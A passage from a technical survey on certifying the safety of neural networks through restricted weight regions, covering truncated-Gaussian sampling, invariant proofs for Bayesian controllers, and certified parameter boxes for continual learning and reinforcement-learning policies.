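With thousands of weights, the acceptance rate of a box can be hopelessly small. If the weights are independent Gaussians, however, there is no need to reject whole vectors. The restricted distribution is then a product of truncated Gaussians, and the system can draw each weight separately. For a weight with interval $[l_j, u_j]$, set $a_j = (l_j - \mu_j)/s_j$ and $b_j = (u_j - \mu_j)/s_j$, draw $U_j$ uniformly from $[0, 1]$, and compute

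$$w_j = \mu_j + s_j\, \Phi^{-1}\Big(\Phi(a_j) + U_j\,\big[\Phi(b_j) - \Phi(a_j)\big]\Big).$$

Every vector drawn this way lies in the box.

Another option is to run a verifier on each draw and keep the networks it proves safe. This needs no certified region, and the acceptance rate can be as high as $P_{\text{safe}}$. It suits a manufacturer who draws one network and ships it, but it is too slow for a controller that redraws its weights many times a second.

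Neither form of rejection helps when $q$ gives safe weights almost no probability. In an experiment in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), rejection sampling accepted none of the available weight vectors from an ordinary Bayesian network, but it worked well for a network whose prior already incorporated the constraint.

### The cost in fit and uncertainty

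Restriction changes the distribution that training produced, and the size of the change depends only on $q(A)$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_A \,\|\, q\big) = \ln \frac{1}{q(A)}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(q_A,\, q\big) = 1 - q(A).$$

If $A$ has probability 0.95, restricting the network to $A$ changes each averaged class probability by at most 0.05. The formula gives no useful limit when $A$ has probability $10^{-8}$, and the restricted network may then fit the data much better or much worse than the original.

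Conditioning on all of $H$ would remove only unsafe weights. If $q$ were the exact posterior, the result would be the posterior given the data and that the specification holds. Conditioning on a smaller set $A$ also removes safe weights, including some that fit the data well. In the two-weight network, conditioning on the safe half-plane $w_2 \le 0$ would leave only networks that always output zero.

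Truncation also makes the network look more certain than the data justify. Cutting a Gaussian at $\lambda$ standard deviations on either side of its mean leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by

$$1 - \frac{2\lambda\, \varphi(\lambda)}{2\Phi(\lambda) - 1}.$$

The standard deviation falls to 88% of its original value for $\lambda = 2$, to 74% for $\lambda = 1.5$ and to 28% for $\lambda = 0.5$. The standard deviation of a linear neuron's output shrinks by the same factor, on inputs outside $T$ as well as inside it. One of the main reasons for using a Bayesian network is that a wide spread in its output can warn that an input is unfamiliar, and a narrow box can remove this warning.

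### A controller that runs forever

Lechner and colleagues used restriction in 2021 to make Bayesian controllers safe with certainty. Their controller sits in a loop with a physical system. At each step it observes the state $x_t$, draws fresh weights $w_t$ and chooses an action, which leads to the next state:

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\, \pi_{w_t}(x_t)\big).$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the network with weights $w$, and $f$ describes the system's dynamics. No run starting in a given set $X_0$ should ever reach a set $X_u$ of unsafe states. A high probability of safety at each step is not enough, because a fixed chance of failure per step makes eventual failure certain. Simulation cannot prove safety either, because every simulated run is finite.

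Checking each network on its own would also miss some failures. Suppose network 1 moves the system from state $a$ to state $b$ and from $b$ back to $a$, while network 2 keeps it at $a$ but sends it from $b$ to an unsafe state. Starting from $a$, each network is safe alone, but using network 1 and then network 2 takes the system to the unsafe state.

The proof of safety therefore has to cover all the permitted weights at once. Lechner and colleagues take a weight box $W$ centred on the means and look for a safe positive invariant, a set $I$ of states that satisfies

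$$X_0 \subseteq I, \qquad I \cap X_u = \emptyset, \qquad f\big(x, \pi_w(x)\big) \in I \ \text{ for every } x \in I \text{ and } w \in W.$$

A run starts in $I$, and each step from a state in $I$ leads to another state in $I$. By induction the run never leaves $I$, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

A system with one state variable and one weight illustrates the restriction. Let $x_{t+1} = (1 - w_t)\,x_t$, with runs starting in $[-0.6, 0.6]$ and failing if $|x|$ reaches 1.2. If $w_t$ always lies in $[0, 2]$, the factor $1 - w_t$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so the starting interval is an invariant. If $q$ is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, $[0, 2]$ extends two standard deviations each side of the mean and contains 95% of draws. Without the restriction, a draw above 3 or below $-1$ would take the system from $x = 0.6$ to failure in one step.

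### Searching for an invariant

For larger systems, Lechner and colleagues represent the invariant with a second, ordinary neural network $g$, where $I = \{x : g(x) \ge 0\}$. They train $g$ to place sampled initial states inside $I$ and sampled unsafe states outside it. An optional "bootstrapping" step adds random states, each labelled by whether a simulated run from it fails.

A solver then looks for a counterexample to each of the three conditions. If it finds an initial state outside $I$ or an unsafe state inside $I$, that state is added to the training data with the correct label. A counterexample to the third condition is a pair of states $(x, x')$ where $x$ is in $I$, $x'$ is not, and some permitted weights take the system from $x$ to $x'$. Training can fix this by removing $x$ from $I$ or adding $x'$ to it. If the solver shows that there are no counterexamples, $I$ is an invariant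 and the proof is complete.

The solver has to consider every network in the weight box. Lechner and colleagues eliminate the weights from the constraints as Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal do, and prove that the encoding is exact for fully connected ReLU networks. In their experiments the dynamics are piecewise linear, so the whole check is a mixed-integer linear program. To find a large box, they start with a small one and widen it until the proof fails or time runs out.

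The printed algorithm returns "Unsafe" when it times out, but a timeout does not show that the weight box is unsafe, because a different invariant might exist. Lechner and colleagues leave methods for refuting a weight box to future work.

### Box widths and network sizes

The experiments cover an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task. Each controller has one hidden layer of 16 units and was tested in two versions, one with uncertainty only in the weights and biases after the hidden layer and one with uncertainty in all of them. The table gives the widest box proved safe for each controller. The acceptance rates and remaining spreads follow from the box widths and layer sizes, assuming independent Gaussian weights.

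| Controller | Uncertain weights and biases | Half-width of the box, in standard deviations | Acceptance rate | Remaining spread of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, output layer | 17 | 2 | 0.45 | 88% |
| Linear system, all layers | 65 | 0.5 | $8 \times 10^{-28}$ | 28% |
| Pendulum, output layer | 17 | 2 | 0.45 | 88% |
| Pendulum, all layers | 65 | 1.5 | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 74% |
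| Collision avoidance, output layer | 51 | 2 | 0.093 | 88% |
| Collision avoidance, all layers | 115 | 1.5 | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ | 74% |

Plain rejection sampling would be practical for the controllers with an uncertain output layer. For the linear system with all layers uncertain, it would need about $10^{27}$ attempts per step, so the controller would have to draw each weight from its truncated Gaussian instead. The results include box widths and running times, but not how well the restricted controllers perform or how much useful uncertainty they keep.

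Only one of the six searches, for a box of 0.2 standard deviations, succeeded without retraining on counterexamples. All six succeeded with retraining and bootstrapping, in 40 to 877 seconds.

The collision-avoidance task is a weak test of infinite-horizon safety. An intruder starts at distance 5 and comes one unit closer at each step. The appendix also places the unsafe states at distance 5. This must be a misprint, because some initial states would then be unsafe and no invariant could exist. If the intended distance is 0, a collision can happen only at the fifth step.

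Lechner and colleagues also sketch a way to keep a controller safe while it learns. After each training step, the algorithm moves any mean that has left the verified box back to the nearest point inside it. They do not test it, but later work on ordinary networks relies on the same operation.

### Certified regions for model updates

Retraining a deployed model on new data can damage what it already does well. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed a safeguard in December 2025: certify a region of parameters around the current model in advance, then keep every later update inside it. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of an ordinary network, and let $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ measure its error on an example. The ideal region solves

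$$\max_{R}\ |R| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \ \text{ for every } \theta' \in R,$$

where $R$ is connected and contains the current parameters, and $|R|$ is its size. In the experiments $\phi$ is one minus accuracy, so the specification sets a minimum accuracy on a kind of data. Unlike a specification $(T, S)$, it allows some wrong outputs.

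This problem is intractable, so they restrict $R$ to boxes and replace the expectation with an average over $n$ examples. Interval propagation gives an upper limit $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ on the error for each example over the whole box. With a penalty $\lambda \ge 0$ for breaking the constraint, the problem becomes

$$\max_{R}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ |R| + \lambda\Big(\delta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_{\text{IBP}}(R, x_i, y_i)\Big).$$

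The algorithm alternates gradient steps on the box and on $\lambda$. (The printed steps have the wrong signs for this formula.) Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the average probability of the correct class instead. A separate check certifies the accuracy of the finished box, so poor optimisation gives a small box rather than a false certificate.

Because the guarantee relies on a sample, it is statistical with respect to the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, guaranteeing 90% accuracy with 99% confidence from 10,000 examples requires a certified accuracy of about 91.5% on those examples. The examples must also not have been used to choose the box, because otherwise the optimiser could fit the box to their peculiarities.

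After each training step, the algorithm clips every parameter to its interval. To protect several earlier tasks, it clips the parameters to the intersection of those tasks' boxes.

The size of a box alone is a poor guide to its usefulness. The optimiser tends to widen the intervals of parameters that hardly affect the output, while parameters needed for the next task stay almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes during the optimisation and choose among them later. On a version of the handwritten digits divided into successive tasks, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an unguided box. It rose to 73% when they used a small sample of data from the next task to select which parameters to free and froze the other 82.5%. Without data from the next task, the best accuracy was about 39%.

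The digit experiments used a small convolutional network and five tasks of two digits each. The method was competitive with standard techniques that offer no guarantee. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet, an earlier method with certified intervals. For CIFAR-10, a larger image network was trained on the first task, and then only its final classifier was certified and updated.

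In the tests with foundation models, "safe" means that a classifier keeps a minimum accuracy on its first task. Each test trains a linear classifier on numerical representations of text from a fixed commercial or open model. In the hate-speech test, the first task is Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments. The certificate guarantees a minimum balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) on Jigsaw while the classifier learns from five other hate-speech datasets. A second test does the same for sentiment, starting with English reviews and adding other languages. The certified minimums were nontrivial, and accuracy on the new tasks was often close to that of a baseline without a guarantee. The guarantees cover the classifier's accuracy, not the text a language model might write, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe them as preserving alignment.

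### Safe updates for learned policies

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified regions to reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns from rewards which action to take in each state. Beforehand, an action is labelled unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. A state with at least one unsafe action is safety-critical. The specification requires the policy's highest-scoring action to be safe in every safety-critical state of the original task.

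Several actions may be safe, so this rule has the same nonconvex form as "never advise descent". Anisimov and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition on the softmax probabilities. If $m$ actions are safe, their combined probability must exceed $m/(1+m)$. The most probable safe action then has a probability above $1/(1+m)$, while the unsafe actions together have less than $1/(1+m)$, so the top action is safe. With three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75. A policy can fail this condition and still be safe. For example, a single safe action with probability 0.25 is the most probable action if four unsafe ones have probability 0.1875 each.

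The method finds a large box around the original policy in which this condition holds in every safety-critical state. It then trains on the new task and clips the parameters to this box after each update. There are finitely many states and the check covers every critical one, so it has no sampling error.

The labels cover only the next step, but they imply lasting safety in the original task. The method assumes that every safety-critical state has a safe action, and a safe action always leads to a safe state. The safe states therefore form an invariant in the sense of Lechner and colleagues.

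The experiments use two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes move between tasks. The table shows averages on a 4 by 4 grid after training on the new task.

| Method | Critical states with a safe action, original task | Safe episodes, original task | Success on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
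| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to weights that mattered for the old task but does not forbid them. In the other grid world, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, every episode on the original task was safe under all three methods. Under each of the two alternatives, the agent still preferred an unsafe action in about 7% of critical states, but the episodes happened not to reach those states.

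On an 8 by 8 lake, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the original task, but its success rate on the new task fell to 88%, while the alternatives stayed at 100%. The 88% and its standard deviation of 0.33 match seven successes in eight runs, although the paper describes ten runs. The policies have two hidden layers of either 64 or 256 units each, which gives roughly 5,600 or 73,000 parameters.

### One region or all the safe weights

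The methods of 2025 and 2026 start from one model and need only one region of weights around it. They don't use a weight distribution or the region's probability. $P_{\text{safe}}$, by contrast, is the probability of all the safe weights, including those in separate parts of weight space.

The two aims can favour different boxes. SafeAdapt maximises the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths, so doubling any half-width adds the same amount to the objective. For a Gaussian weight and an interval centred on its mean, doubling the half-width from one standard deviation to two raises the interval's probability from 0.68 to 0.95, while doubling it from ten to twenty adds almost nothing. A box can also be useful for only one of the aims. The box for the linear controller with all layers uncertain makes that controller safe forever, but the lower bound it gives on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for single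 draws is $8 \times 10^{-28}$, which is hardly better than zero.

*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) bounds a probability of safety after several parties combine their separately trained Bayesian models. It does this by certifying weight boxes with interval propagation. The paper notes that safe local models do not guarantee a safe combined model, just as averaging two safe weight vectors can produce an unsafe network.

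Each of these guarantees covers only the inputs in its specification. Lechner and colleagues prove safety for states inside the invariant and for the dynamics $f$ they assume, so the proof doesn't cover a real pendulum with more friction or mass. SafeAdapt certifies the agent's safety in the original lake but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the holes in the new one.

Network size also limits these methods. Lechner and colleagues' exact encoding has handled 115 uncertain weights. Interval propagation runs on far larger networks, but its bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the optimiser may leave the early layers practically frozen as a result. In their foundation-model tests, they avoid the problem by certifying a single linear layer, for which interval propagation gives the exact worst case on each example. The certificate depends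 on the text model beneath that layer staying fixed, so replacing that model with a newer version would require a new certificate.
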